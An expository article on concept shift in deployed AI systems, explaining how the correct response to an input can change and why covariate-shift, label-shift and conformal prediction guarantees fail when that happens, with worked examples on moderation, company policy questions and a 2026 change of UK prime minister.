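# Concept shift in deployed AI systems: when the correct response to an input changes

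## What does it mean for the correct response to an input to change?

In machine learning, concept shift occurs when the correct response to an input changes. A system typically learns from a fixed set of past examples and is then used in a world that keeps changing. Many of those changes only alter the mix of inputs the system receives. Concept shift can make the old answer wrong even for an input the system has handled many times before.

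The correct answer to the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" changed in 2026, although the wording of the question stayed the same. The answer had been "Keir Starmer" since 5 July 2024, when Starmer (2024), in *Keir Starmer's first speech as Prime Minister*, announced that he had accepted the king's invitation to form a government. Andy Burnham became leader of the governing Labour Party on Friday 17 July 2026, but the correct answer remained "Keir Starmer" until Monday 20 July, when Charles III asked Burnham to form a government, according to Lawless (2026) in *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s*.

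### Inputs, correct responses and the answer key

The input, X, is what the system receives. The correct response, Y, is the answer or action that counts as right for that input at that time. The answer key is the rule that gives the correct response to each input at a given time. For the question above, the answer key gives "Keir Starmer" on 19 July 2026 and "Andy Burnham" on 21 July.

Often the recorded input leaves the correct response open. Two patients with identical test results may have different diseases. For this reason Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, reject the older idea of a concept as a function from inputs to labels and work with probabilities instead. P(Y|X) is the probability of each response given the input. P(X) describes how common each input is, and P(Y) how common each class of response is. The joint distribution of inputs and responses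 then splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The left-hand split describes what response an input calls for, and the right-hand split describes what inputs of a given class look like. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the left-hand split when the input causes the class, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and the right-hand split when the class causes the input, as when a disease determines the symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt that the distinction helps much, because in many real tasks some features cause the class and others result from it, and most learning methods use only the correlation between features and class.

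Each way of factoring the joint distribution P(X, Y) suggests a kind of shift in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Label shift, known in the older literature as prior probability shift, changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and responses.

A moderation example shows all three. Suppose a platform removes scams and allows everything else, and a model must judge the post "Two spare festival tickets, £80 each, message me." Scams make up 10 percent of all posts. This wording appears in 2 percent of scam posts and 1 percent of honest ones, so about 18 percent of posts with this wording are scams.

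| Shift | What happens | What holds still | Share of posts with this wording that the platform should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Festival season arrives, and the wording goes from 1.1 to 5 percent of all posts | The mix of correct responses for each wording | 18 percent, as before |
| Label shift | Scams go from 10 to 40 percent of all posts | How scammers write, and how honest sellers write | 57 percent |
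| Concept shift | The platform bans ticket resale | The posts that arrive | 100 percent |

The 57 percent comes from Bayes' rule: 0.02 × 0.40 divided by (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60). The more likely verdict on the post has changed from "allow" to "remove", although the platform has the same rules and nobody writes differently. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that label shift can alter P(Y|X) wherever the classes overlap. Defining concept shift as any change in P(Y|X) would therefore include label shift. It is more useful to define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) that new class frequencies alone do not explain. The resale ban meets this definition because it made every copy of the ticket post a violation. Honest sellers used to write that post too, so an increase in scams could not have had the same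 effect unless scams reached 100 percent of all posts.

Sometimes the correct response changes because a category is redefined. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a prognosis task for flu patients with two classes, "remission" and "complications", in which more conditions later count as complications. Webb and colleagues mention tax law, where an amendment changes which taxpayers are compliant. The correct response can also change without a redefinition. In another example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10 percent of each are defective. The factory then improves product a until only 5 percent are defective, while the meaning of "defective" stays the same. Product a's share of all defective items falls from a half to a third, so P(X|Y) changes along with P(Y|X), and reweighting the classes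 cannot reproduce the change. The answer to the prime minister question also changes without a redefinition, since the rule has always been to name whoever holds the office.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues limit concept shift to cases where the conditional distribution changes but the marginal distribution does not, for instance when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. They set aside cases where both change because they considered them rarer and impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to believe such cases are rare. Adding two units to every measurement is enough to change both distributions. Such cases seem plausible for deployed language models too, because a change of prime minister changes the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" and presumably also how many people ask.

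### Real drift, virtual drift and a tangle of names

Researchers who study data streams say "drift" rather than "shift". *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) that does not affect P(Y|X). Its example is a reader of property news who is looking for a flat, so articles about dwelling houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. A new editor with a different style causes virtual drift, because the articles change but their relevance does not. Real drift occurs when the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. Articles about holiday homes then become relevant, and those about dwelling houses stop being relevant. Only this second change makes the old model obsolete, and it can't be detected from the incoming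 articles alone.

Real concept drift is thus the nearest equivalent of concept shift, but a reader who goes to the literature with these definitions will soon meet others:

- *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, covariate shift included.
- *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y), the opposite conditional.
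- *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" both as a name for a change in P(Y|X) and as a name for any sudden drift.
- Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, which is exactly what the usual definition rules out.

The term "virtual drift" has also been used inconsistently. Gama and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper, where it meant an apparent change that comes from an incomplete description of the data, not from a change in reality.

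One substantive disagreement concerns label shift. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) classify it as virtual drift, arguing that it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. That holds when each input can belong to only one class, but not for the ticket post, which both scammers and honest sellers write. Most hard moderation cases are more like the ticket post.

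### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

In sudden drift, the correct answer changes at one moment, as it did when Burnham became prime minister at his audience at Buckingham Palace. He is the seventh prime minister since 2016, so the answer to who holds the office has changed six times in about ten years. In incremental drift, the change passes through many intermediate stages. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out, and the average house price changes in much the same way.

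"Gradual" has a technical meaning that is easy to miss. In gradual drift the old and the new key are both in use for a while, and the old one turns up less and less often. The property reader, having bought the house, keeps going back to the old interest for some time before dropping it. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift and write it as a mixture, (1 − f) P_old + f P_new, in which f climbs from 0 to 1. (They keep the word "gradual" for any change that proceeds in small steps.)

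In recurring drift, an earlier correct response becomes correct again. The answer to "What time is it in New York when it is noon in London?" is 7 a.m. for most of the year, but 8 a.m. for a few weeks each March and about a week each autumn, because the two countries change their clocks on different dates. Researchers disagree about whether such cycles count as drift. Webb and colleagues treat the four seasons as a standard case of cyclical drift. *Learning from Data Streams* excludes them because hotter weather every summer is part of the concept. The disagreement is over whether the date is part of the input. If it is, the clock question has a fixed answer for each date, and only the date changes.

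Drift also has a scope, which Webb and colleagues define as the part of the input space where P(Y|X) changes. A new kind of fraud changes the correct label for transactions that fit the new pattern, but not for older kinds of fraud. For a general-purpose model, the scope of any single change is usually tiny. Burnham's appointment changed the answers to questions about the British government but not to questions about arithmetic. Such a model's answers become outdated at different rates in different areas, and an average error rate can hide an area in which every answer is wrong.

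### What concept shift is not

A developer may update a model so that it answers an old question differently. If the correct answer is the same as before, only the model has changed, and its error rate may rise or fall. The old labelled examples are still valid after such an update, so the developer can use them to test the new model. After concept shift, some of the labels are wrong, and testing against them counts outdated answers as correct. The distinction is less clear when the developer also writes the rules that the model should follow, because revising a usage policy changes which answers are correct. Lesort and colleagues describe a similar case, "criterion drift", in which the data stay the same and the learner's objective changes. They note that it affects learning just as real drift does, since the expected behaviour changes in both cases.

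Disagreement among annotators at one moment is not concept shift either. If 60 of 100 annotators would remove a post and 40 would allow it, P(Y|X) is spread over two responses. If the split is still 60 to 40 six months later, there has been no shift, but a change to 40 to 60 would be a shift even though people disagree as much as before. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) treats time as a random variable, so that real drift is a statistical dependence between label and date once the input is known. If the date adds no information about the label beyond what the input gives, the disagreement is ordinary uncertainty. A small panel can mislead, because five annotators who split three to two in January and two to three in June may have differed only by chance.

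In discussions of large models, concept shift is most often confused with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A moderation model that has seen only English posts may do badly on Welsh ones, even though the correct responses to those posts have not changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces distribution shift as the problem of performing robustly on specialised tasks and on inputs unlike the training data. Yet its remedies include document retrieval, model editing and fine-tuning on new knowledge, which one would also use when a familiar question has a new answer. The two problems require different data. More Welsh posts, labelled at any time under the same rules, would help with unfamiliar inputs. For concept shift, Kouw and Loog point out, adaptation is impossible without labelled data from the new setting, since estimating P(Y|X) requires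 seeing inputs and responses together. In practice, those labels must be established after deployment, under the rules then in force.

### Calibration data, coverage and conformal prediction

Developers and regulators would like a guarantee that a deployed system will rarely err. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide this kind of guarantee for any model that can rank or score possible answers. It outputs a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. This rate is called the coverage.

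The method needs calibration data, which are examples with known correct responses that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the developer has 99 such posts for the moderation model.

1. For each post, take the probability that the model gave to the correct response and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the correct response surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
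3. For a new post, output every response whose score would be at most 0.70, which is to say every response to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives "allow" a probability of 0.82 and "remove" 0.18 for the ticket post, the set contains only "allow". For a post where the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both labels, and a human can decide.

If the new post comes from the same process as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance (or slightly more, if scores tie) of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct response. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large, uninformative sets.

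However, the guarantee is for average coverage over all posts. On the ticket wording, the set "allow" misses the 18 percent of cases that are scams, and higher coverage on other posts makes up for it. If the platform then bans resale, coverage on that wording drops from 82 percent to zero, even though the model, the threshold and the set for the ticket post stay the same. Overall coverage falls by just under one percentage point, because the wording accounts for only 1.1 percent of posts. The theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds, because new posts and their correct responses no longer come from the same process as the calibration data.

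Researchers have relaxed that condition for milder changes, mainly by giving more weight to the calibration examples that deployment makes more common. Covariate-shift methods allow P(X) to change but hold P(Y|X) fixed, while label-shift methods allow P(Y) to change but hold P(X|Y) fixed. Both assume that one of the two conditional distributions is the same before and after deployment, which we may call the fixed-conditional premise. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, answer questions about a changing world, apply rules that institutions revise, face people who try to deceive them and increasingly act on their surroundings. How often does deploying them change the correct response to an input, and what happens to guarantees that assume it stays the same?

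## What do covariate-shift and label-shift methods assume, and what breaks when the assumption fails?

A model's error rate on labelled examples often no longer applies after deployment, because real users send a different mix of prompts. Their prompts are free to collect, but establishing the correct response to each one takes time and money, so a developer may want to correct the old figure using unlabelled prompts alone. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, points out that this requires some assumption about how the data have changed. Covariate-shift methods assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed, and label-shift methods assume that P(X|Y) does.

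### Importance weighting

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It weights each calibration example by the density ratio, which is how common the example's input is in deployment divided by how common it is in the calibration data.

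Let P stand for probabilities in the calibration data and Q for probabilities in deployment. Let L(x, y) be 1 if the model's answer to input x differs from the correct response y, and 0 if it matches. The derivation takes four lines:

1. The error rate in deployment is Σ Q(x, y) L(x, y), summed over all inputs and responses.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) gives Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × L(x, y). This requires every pair of input and response that occurs in deployment to occur in the calibration data too.
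3. Splitting both joint distributions gives Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × [Q(y|x) / P(y|x)] × L(x, y).
4. **If Q(y|x) = P(y|x), the second ratio is 1 and cancels.** What remains is Σ P(x, y) w(x) L(x, y), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) is the density ratio.

The last line is a weighted average over the old labelled examples. The developer can compute it because estimating w(x) requires only old and new inputs. Without the cancellation, the weight would also contain Q(y|x), which the developer could estimate only with labelled examples from deployment.

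Subtracting line 4 from line 1 gives the exact size of the mistake when the premise fails:

true error − weighted estimate = Σ Q(x) [Q(y|x) − P(y|x)] L(x, y)

This expression no longer contains the density ratio, so estimating the ratio more accurately does not reduce the error. Collecting more old examples does not reduce it either.

For example, a company assistant might answer yes/no questions from staff. Type A questions are about whether the company will reimburse an expense, and type B questions are about whether a contract needs legal review. In the calibration data, 80 percent of questions are type A. The assistant gets 2 percent of type A questions wrong and 10 percent of type B, so its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent.

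After release, type A falls from 80 percent of questions to 50 percent, so the weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for type A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for type B. In 1,000 old examples, the assistant made 16 errors on type A and 20 on type B. After weighting, these count as 10 and 50 errors, which correctly predicts an error rate of 6 percent without any new labels.

The company then revises its expenses policy, which reverses the correct answer to half of the type A questions. The assistant keeps giving the old answers. If it was equally accurate on both halves before the change, it is now wrong on 98 percent of the reversed questions and still wrong on 2 percent of the others, or 50 percent of type A questions overall.

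| Situation | Type A share | Error on A | Error on B | True error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| New mix of questions | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| New mix and new policy | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 6% |

The estimate stays at 6 percent because it depends on the old labels, the assistant's answers and the mix of questions, and the policy revision changed none of these.

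Better weights could not correct the estimate even if the developer knew exactly what the new policy said. If the old policy always reimbursed an expense and the new one never does, the calibration data contain no example of that question paired with the answer "no", so the ratio in line 2 has a zero in its denominator. Weighting only changes how much existing pairs count, so someone would have to relabel the old questions under the new policy to get the missing ones. Tasche's framework excludes such cases by requiring that any combination of input and label with zero probability before the shift still has zero probability after it, which Tasche describes as a rather strong assumption.

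### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, carried the same weights over to prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction with 99 calibration examples gives each score a one-hundredth share and reserves the last hundredth for the new input. The weighted version gives calibration example i a share of

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

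and reserves w(x) divided by the same total for the new input x, whose unknown score it treats as infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of shares reaches 90 percent. Suppose that 79 of the company's 99 calibration questions are type A and 20 are type B, and that a new type A question arrives. Each old type A question then has a share of 0.625 percent and each type B question 2.5 percent, and the remaining 0.625 percent belongs to the new question.

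The theorem guarantees that the set contains the correct response with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the developer is willing to accept. It holds for any model and any way of scoring answers, on these conditions:

- The calibration examples are independent draws from P, and the new case is an independent draw from Q.
- Q(y|x) = P(y|x).
- There is overlap, meaning that every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in the calibration data.
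- The developer knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and each time drew a test set in which some kinds of measurement were over-represented. On these sets, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90 percent target covered the true value 82.2 percent of the time, while the weighted version, given the true density ratio, covered it 90.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence that weighting corrects for covariate shift. The experiment did not test concept shift, because they built each test set by resampling complete records, so every input kept its original response.

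Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The usual rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 of the company's old questions, 800 of type A and 200 of type B, this gives 640, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 unweighted examples. If a few examples carry most of the weight, the effective sample size can become very small.

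Much of the later work tries to estimate the density ratio accurately and keep the weights from becoming too large. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, note that the guarantee is exact only with the true ratio, and that coverage otherwise depends on the estimate's accuracy. They choose bounded weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones as closely as possible, and one variant makes no prediction for inputs with too little overlap. On molecular benchmarks, their approach cut the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. Their error bound has a term for the remaining mismatch between old and new inputs, a term that shrinks as the effective sample size grows, and a small approximation term. None of these terms measures a change in the correct responses, because the derivation assumes that the distribution of responses given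 an input is the same in the old and new data.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues needs the covariate-shift assumption to hold. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the deployment distribution must also be fixed in advance and cannot depend on which calibration examples were drawn.

### Correcting for label shift with a confusion matrix

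Label shift requires a different correction. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It was trained in August on data in which about 0.1 percent of patients had pneumonia. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5 percent of patients. The hospital wants to know how many actually have it but has no new diagnoses to compare with the predictions.

The method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Writing ŷ for the model's prediction, the derivation runs as follows:

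1. The share of each prediction in deployment is Q(ŷ) = Σ Q(ŷ|y) Q(y), summed over the true classes.
2. **If Q(x|y) = P(x|y), then Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y)**, because the model sees only x and its prediction can depend on the true class only through x. So Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) Q(y).
3. The developer knows P(ŷ|y) from the old labelled data and can count Q(ŷ) in deployment. Only the class frequencies Q(y) are unknown, and inverting the confusion matrix gives them.

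The method of Lipton and colleagues also requires that every class met in deployment occur in the old data and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, invertibility means that the model flags the classes at different rates. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, which makes the method attractive for systems that a developer can query but not inspect.

Take a content filter that flags 90 percent of harmful posts and 5 percent of harmless ones. If a share h of posts is harmful, the filter flags a share 0.90h + 0.05(1 − h). Solving for h gives

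h = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.85

When the filter flags 13.5 percent of traffic, the estimated harmful share is 0.085 / 0.85, or 10 percent. If a wave of abuse doubled the harmful share to 20 percent, the filter would flag 22 percent, and the formula would correctly return 20 percent.

Now suppose the platform narrows its definition of harm and allows half of the posts it used to count as harmful. People post the same things as before. The filter still flags 13.5 percent of posts, and the estimated share of harmful posts stays at 10 percent, but the true share is 5 percent.

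The derivation goes wrong in line 2, which uses the filter's old flag rate for harmless posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 100 used to be harmful, and the filter flagged 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. After the revision, 50 posts are harmful. If the filter was equally good at catching both halves of the old harmful class, it flags 45 of these 50, so its rate on harmful posts is still 90 percent. But the harmless class now includes the 50 reclassified posts, which look just like harmful ones, and the filter flags 90 of the 950 harmless posts, or 9.5 percent instead of 5. With the new rate, the formula gives the right answer of 5 percent, but measuring that rate requires posts labelled under the new definition. The share of flagged posts that deserve removal has also dropped from two thirds to one third.

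Lipton and colleagues also use the estimated class frequencies to retrain the model, weighting each class by Q(y) / P(y). Here both estimated weights are 1, so retraining would change nothing. Supplying the true frequencies wouldn't fix the filter either, because it would make the filter less likely to flag posts of every kind, while the platform wants it to stop flagging one kind and treat the rest as before. The conformal version of the correction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas, has the same limitation.

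### Weaker assumptions

Researchers have tried to relax the assumption that P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stays fixed. Tasche studies "factorizable joint shift", in which the ratio Q(x, y) / P(x, y) is a product of one function of the input and one function of the label. This covers covariate shift, label shift and any sequence of the two. Both conditional distributions may change, so the family appears broad.

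It still doesn't cover most policy revisions. With two classes, the product form implies that the odds between them change by the same factor for every input. In the ticket example from the previous section, the rise in scams from 10 to 40 percent of posts multiplied the odds of "remove" by six for every wording. The ban on ticket resale affected only resale posts, so no single factor can reproduce its effect.

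Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, go further and let the factor differ between groups. In their example, the share of people with a disease falls from 20 to 10 percent among those aged 40 or under and rises from 40 to 50 percent among those over 40. The two age groups are equally large, so the overall share stays at 30 percent, and a label-shift method that uses only overall class frequencies makes no correction. This is a concept shift under the definition used here, because a patient's chance of having the disease has changed while the overall class frequencies have not. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk can still correct for it without new diagnoses by estimating each age group's new rate from the unlabelled patients and multiplying the odds by that group's factor, which here is 0.44 for the younger group and 1.5 for the older.

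They can do this because they assume that another conditional distribution, that of symptoms given age and disease status, has not changed. The symptoms therefore still provide information about the new disease rates. A revised definition of the disease would break this assumption, just as the narrower definition of harm broke the assumption behind the filter estimate. So developers can correct some kinds of concept shift without fresh labels, but only if they know which other relation has stayed the same.

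### Recent guarantees for language models

Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning apply these ideas to language models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into an embedding, because nobody can reliably estimate a density ratio over raw text. The embedding is a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier then learns to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts, and its output gives the density ratio. The method also caps the share of the weight reserved for the new prompt, because an unfamiliar prompt could otherwise receive so much weight that the prediction set would include every possible answer.

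The experiments tested the method on 16 open models with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target was 90 percent coverage. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and for several models it was below 90 percent on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised median coverage for every model but produced somewhat larger prediction sets.

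The general theorem in this paper does not require P(Y|X) to stay fixed. It guarantees 90 percent coverage minus a penalty that depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between calibration and deployment. The scores depend on the correct answers, so the developer cannot measure the penalty without deployment labels. To show when the penalty is small, Lin and colleagues assume that prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both settings, and that this distribution changes smoothly from one embedding to the next. This again assumes a fixed conditional distribution, now of scores given the embedding. When the company reverses its answer on an expense, the question keeps its embedding, but the score of the correct answer might jump from 0.02 to 0.98. The theorem remains true, but the penalty may be too large for the guarantee to be of much use. The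 experiment does not test this case, because moving from one MMLU subject to another changes the questions but not their answers. Lin and colleagues list stale knowledge as future work.

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses conformal prediction to reduce social bias in a model's written reasoning. At each step, it compares the model's predictions for the original prompt with those for a copy in which neutral markers replace sensitive words such as "Latino". It then restricts the next token (a word or word fragment) to candidates that are plausible under both. The calibrated set is supposed to contain the correct next token at least 1 − α of the time.

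The paper's theorem on prompt drift gives a lower bound of 1 − ρα on coverage when no input is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in calibration. The proof multiplies the probability of a miss in calibration by the largest density ratio. But a miss depends on the correct token as well as the input, so using a ratio over inputs alone is valid only if the correct token has the same distribution for each input in deployment as in calibration.

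The company assistant shows what happens when the assumption fails. Each of its answers can be treated as a prediction set with one member. The old miss rate was 3.6 percent and the largest density ratio is 2.5, so the theorem limits the new miss rate to at most 9 percent. With the new mix of questions, the miss rate is 6 percent, which is within the limit. After the policy revision it is 30 percent, although the density ratio, and therefore the limit, is unchanged.

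Fayyazi and colleagues checked the theorem by calibrating LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released in 2023, on one set of prompts and testing it on prompts in a different style and on different topics. With a 90 percent target, coverage was 91 percent on prompts of the original kind, 88 percent after the change of style and 87 percent after the change of topic. They estimated the largest density ratios for the two shifts at 1.3 and 1.4, for which the theorem guarantees 87 and 86 percent coverage, so the results agree closely with it. Both tests changed the prompts but not what counted as correct. The paper recommends monitoring for drift and recalibrating periodically. Recalibration would also help with concept shift if the new calibration set has fresh labels.

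### When more old data makes predictions worse

Developers use old examples to train models as well as to measure their errors. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) proves that training on more old examples can make a model perform worse.

They study ridge regression, a simple method whose behaviour they can calculate exactly. Each input x is a list of numbers called features, and the response is y = β · x plus random noise, where the vector β contains the weight of each feature. Ridge regression estimates β by minimising the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on large coefficients, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Concept shift changes the true coefficients from β to β′ after training, while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

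The simplest case has uncorrelated features with equal variance, and a penalty that is the best choice for the old relation. With no training data, the model predicts zero for everything, and its expected squared error (leaving out the unavoidable noise) is |β′|². With unlimited data it learns the old coefficients perfectly, and its error is |β′ − β|². Between these extremes the error moves steadily in one direction as the number of examples grows, in the limit where there are very many features and examples. More old data therefore helps if the new coefficients are closer to the old ones than to zero, and hurts if they are closer to zero. If κ is the length of β′ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them, more data helps exactly when

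κ cos θ > 1/2

Nguyen and colleagues call this boundary a phase transition, by analogy with physics. On the boundary, the amount of training data does not affect the error. The noise level affects how quickly the error changes as data accumulate, but does not move the boundary.

If every effect keeps its direction but shrinks to 40 percent of its old size, the error is 0.16 with no data and 0.36 with unlimited old data, in units of |β|². If the effects keep their overall strength but β rotates, old data helps only if the rotation is less than 60 degrees. If the features are equally important and some stop mattering, old data helps only if more than half keep their effect. If some reverse their effect instead, as the expenses policy did with its answers, the condition implies that old data hurts once more than a quarter have reversed.

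These thresholds depend on measuring squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as −1, a prediction of zero has a squared error of 1 on every question, while a confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4. On a balanced yes/no task scored by the share of wrong answers, a model that had learned the old rules perfectly would still beat random guessing as long as fewer than half of the answers had reversed. The one-quarter threshold is therefore not a general limit for language models. The value of old data depends on how much of the old relation survives, and it can be negative.

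When features differ in variance, a model learns the effects of high-variance features from few examples but needs many to learn those of low-variance features. If a strong concept shift affects the low-variance features, error first falls as training data accumulate, then rises as the model learns effects that no longer hold. If the shift affects the high-variance features, error can rise first and fall later. A developer who tests only two training-set sizes could therefore easily misjudge the error at a third.

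Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained the networks to infer a linear rule with 32 coefficients from examples in the prompt, then tested them on prompts where the examples followed one rule and the correct answer to the final question followed another. Adding examples improved the networks' answers when the two rules were similar and worsened them when the rules were very different. The errors closely matched the theory for ridge regression. Prompts often include many worked examples, and if those examples predate a rule change, adding more of them could make the answers worse.

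Nguyen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing, then shuffled some of the finer visual components between test images so that these components no longer carried information about the label. When they shuffled most of the components, classifiers trained on more images did worse than those trained on fewer. This result is harder to attribute to concept shift alone, because shuffling also produces images unlike any in the training set. The theory covers only linear models and a single abrupt change, and they do not offer a remedy.

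### Where the premise is reasonable

The fixed-conditional premise is safe for some tasks. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 no matter who asks or when. If users of an arithmetic tool move from short sums to long ones, its developer can confidently reweight the old error rates, provided the calibration data include enough long sums. The premise is nearly as safe for code judged by fixed tests. A program that passes a set of tests in a given software environment should pass them again next year, unless its behaviour depends on the date or an outside service. The premise fails when a maintainer rewrites the tests or upgrades a library the program relies on.

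Laghuvarapu and colleagues defend the covariate-shift assumption for molecular properties, which follow from physical laws and stay the same under comparable experimental conditions. Lipton and colleagues call the label-shift assumption strong but reasonable in diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. A new strain with different symptoms would violate the assumption, and so would a revised diagnostic standard.

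A general-purpose model handles many such tasks alongside others whose answers change, so the premise can hold for one part of its traffic and fail for another. In the company example, the 10 percent error rate on contract questions is still correct after the expenses policy changes, and only the figures that include expenses are wrong. A developer who reports weighted error rates for each area as well as in total can keep using the old labels wherever there is good reason to think the answers have stayed the same.

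## Is the premise restored if the date, the policy and the situation count as part of the input?

The correct answer to an expenses question changed because the company had a new policy, but the company assistant received only the question. If its input had included the policy, the old question with the old policy would still have the old answer. A defender of the fixed-conditional premise can therefore argue that concept shift is only missing information, and that the remedy is to include the date, the policy in force and, for an agent, the state of its surroundings in the input.

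### The formal argument

The argument becomes precise if every example carries its date, T, as in the definition of real drift by Hinder and colleagues. Three steps then make the drift disappear:

1. Real drift means that Y depends on T even once X is known, so P(Y|X, T) differs between dates for at least some inputs.
2. Define a fuller input X* = (X, T). Its conditional distribution P(Y|X*) is the same thing as P(Y|X, T), a single function that covers all dates at once.
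3. Anyone who knows X* already knows T, so the date cannot add any information about Y. Only the frequency of each X* can differ between calibration and deployment.

Step 3 describes covariate shift, which weighting methods are supposed to handle. The argument does not require T to be a date. Hinder and colleagues mention that T can also identify computers in a network, and it could stand for a hospital, a country or a version of a policy.

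The argument is valid, but it shows only that the function is fixed, not that anyone knows it. If the input is the question of who is British prime minister and the date 21 July 2026, the function already gave "Andy Burnham" in 2024, when nobody could have known that answer.

### Hidden context

The idea goes back at least to *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996). A hidden context is a circumstance that affects the correct response but is missing from the recorded input. Widmer and Kubat point out that "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. They also describe a program that learned to tell when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass work to others. The criterion for overload depended on the kind of work the computers were doing, but the program's input included only the lengths of their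 queues. The same queue lengths could therefore indicate overload at one time and not at another.

Widmer and Kubat's programs learned from a window of recent examples instead of adding the context to the input. They shortened the window when accuracy fell, and later versions stored old rules in case an earlier context returned. Widmer and Kubat cite a theoretical result that no learner can keep up if the changes are unrestricted. For example, if the rule switches at random between "always 0" and "always 1" after every example, past answers don't help predict the next one. If the input included the context, one example from each context would be enough to learn the rule. *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning* (Widmer, 1997) describes programs that learn to detect and use contextual information, which made them substantially more accurate where contexts change.

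Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give a modern version. They write U for a hidden variable that influences both X and Y, and assume that the joint distribution of X and Y given U is the same everywhere. What an observer sees without U is an average:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, u) P(u|X), summed over the values of U

The correct answer to a question can change even when the policy doesn't, if the input omits a detail that the answer depends on. Suppose a company pays for taxis home only after 9 p.m., and staff ask "Can I claim for my taxi home?" without giving the time. If 70 percent of these taxis leave after 9 p.m., the correct answer is "yes" for 70 percent of the questions. If the office moves to earlier hours and the share falls to 20 percent, the correct answer is usually "no", although the policy is the same. Including the departure time in the input restores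 the premise, because the policy then determines the answer.

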